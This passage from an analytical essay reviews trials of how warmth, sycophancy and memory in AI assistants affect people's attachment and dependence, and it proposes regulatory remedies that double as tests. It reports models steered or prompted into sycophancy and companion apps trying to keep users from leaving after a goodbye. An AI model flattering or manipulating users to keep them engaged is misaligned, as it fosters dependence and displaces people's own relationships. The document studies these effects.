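The closest experiment to the two-by-two is in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers controlled how much the model sought a relationship by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal calculations. Its behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm, with claims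 to have experiences of its own. They also randomized whether the model remembered earlier conversations and whether people discussed emotional subjects or British politics.

The model's manner affected how attached people became. When the week's conversations ended, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were 6.0 points sadder on a 100-point scale, and their desire for AI companionship in future was 5.8 points higher. They did not find these versions more helpful, so usefulness probably doesn't explain the difference. Attachment was strongest when the model was moderately warm and weaker when it was extremely warm. On the researchers' scale, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the warmth with the strongest effect.

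Memory had almost no effect on attachment, although participants clearly noticed it. This counts against the idea that memory creates an emotional bond by itself, but it is little evidence about lock-in. Participants had no competing assistant to move to, so losing their history could not deter them from switching. Warm versions without memory also seemed more personalised than cold ones, so a model's manner can be mistaken for a product feature.

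In tests, the steering vector made the model much more sycophantic as well as warmer, so flattery may have produced some of the attachment. Because the researchers created this behaviour themselves, the trial shows how such a model affects people, but not whether a model would behave that way to stay in use.

Warmth lost much of its appeal over time. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, while sadness at parting had grown. Developers often train models on people's preferences after a single exchange, when warmth's advantage is greatest. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may explain why current models are already so sociable. If so, some of the model's contribution to lock-in would come from how the company trained it.

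Sycophancy had a comparable effect in a three-week trial. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. All three assistants had the same instructions on tone and format and kept no record of earlier conversations. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Its advantage over the neutral version was a modest 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and stored history cannot have caused it.

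In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. If a company let users choose a personality, many would therefore choose the version that displaces their friends' advice.

A system prompt is enough to produce such a version. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared two assistants in eight-exchange conversations, with the sycophantic one instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

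### Trials of memory, first contact and habit

Google DeepMind researchers tested memory more directly in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. Depending on the group, the chatbot could draw on earlier sessions, on the person's answers to a questionnaire, or on neither. People felt closer to the chatbot each day in all three groups, and neither kind of personalisation increased that closeness or the number of impossible suggestions people accepted. The memory group did accept a greater number of plausible suggestions, but this result was small and exploratory.

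On the first day, the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, but people were already less willing to take its advice than those with the plain chatbot. The only planned difference at that point was that the personalised versions had instructions on how to tailor their replies. An experiment on memory therefore needs a group whose chatbot has the same instructions but an empty memory. Otherwise, researchers may mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of memory. Five days is also too short to build up a history that would be painful to lose.

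Contact with AI can change people's preferences even when they didn't choose that contact. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

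The experiment used GPT-4o first and then Claude Opus 4.6, with the same procedure and instruction to be supportive. Testing two companies' models in the same setting is close to the second test in the table, but each model had its own study, so the results don't measure the difference between them. The combined effect suggests that a pleasant experience can draw people to AI even when the product has no memory, bundling or pleas to stay. But the alternative was a stranger, and people who had chosen a human found that person less supportive than they expected, so some of the shift toward AI may be a reasonable response to the quality of the help.

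Daily use does not always form a habit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some people talked to a companion chatbot every day and others played word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group (22%) said they had continued, compared with 40 of 65 in the games group (62%). Word games are a demanding comparison, and the groups were small, but the result suggests that daily use at researchers' request is not enough to show that a chatbot is habit-forming.

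### How remedies double as tests

A rule that changes one cause of dependence on commercial AI products also tests how much that cause matters. If dependence fell when companies had to make memories portable and give rivals access to their platforms, that would support the company explanation. If dependence persisted, usefulness or the model's behaviour would have to explain more of it.

A portability rule is a cleaner test than a ban on memory, because an export tool makes leaving easier without making the assistant worse. Suppose a regulator requires such a tool in one country and not in a similar one. The share of users who stay with their assistant falls from 80% to 66% in the first country and from 80% to 78% in the second. Judging by the second country, the first would have lost 2 points without the rule, so the rule accounts for the other 12. If the share of people who use any AI assistant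 stays at 90% in both countries, the rule has reduced vendor lock-in but not dependence on AI.

If nobody left, the company could test the remaining explanations by removing flattery from the model while keeping its accuracy the same. If people then used it less, its behaviour had been keeping them, but if their use didn't change, usefulness would be the better explanation. Regulators could also introduce portability in one region, the change to the model in a second, both in a third and neither in a fourth, to get real figures for all four cells of the two-by-two table.

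A remedy provides little evidence about the cause of lock-in if nobody uses it. Suppose a company shows a notice about its export tool to a random half of its users. Of those who see it, 6% use the tool and 2.5% leave. Of the others, 1% use the tool and 2% leave. The notice raised use of the tool by 5 percentage points and departures by 0.5 points, so about one in ten of the people it persuaded to export left as a result (0.5 / 5). This assumes that the notice affected departures only through the tool. If it also reminded people that they could cancel, the calculation would overstate the tool's effect.

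Rules made for other reasons can also help tell the explanations apart. The EU's orders on WhatsApp and Android take effect on known dates, so researchers can compare use of the platform owners' assistants before and after. In the farewell audit, most companion apps often tried to keep users talking after a first goodbye. A rule against such replies would let researchers test whether they only lengthen visits or also bring people back. Companies may change prices or release new models at the same time, so a comparison group matters here too.

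### The data that only companies hold

AI companies could answer several of these questions from their own records. They know which users got the memory feature late or not at all, how return rates changed with each model, and what their models wrote to users in the weeks before those users cancelled. They also know how much weight user ratings had in training, which outsiders would need to know to interpret a difference between two models. An independent group could check these records without publishing anyone's conversations.

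Companies sometimes share data. OpenAI gave Shi, Fang and colleagues access to conversations from the 28-day trial, and they found that daily use shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI only when the conversations turned personal. Four of the eleven researchers who ran the original trial worked at OpenAI. Their involvement made it possible to run the trial inside ChatGPT, but it is also a reason for other researchers to repeat it.

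No single company can see where its former users go. A cancelled subscription looks the same to OpenAI whether the person moved to Claude or gave up AI, and only giving up AI shows that they could do without it. An outage at one provider briefly tests whether people can do without AI, and it cuts them off whether or not they wanted to leave. The provider's records would show who came back afterwards, and its rivals' records would show who had used another assistant in the meantime. To tell switching from going without, researchers would have to match the two sets of records or follow volunteers who share their records from every assistant they use.
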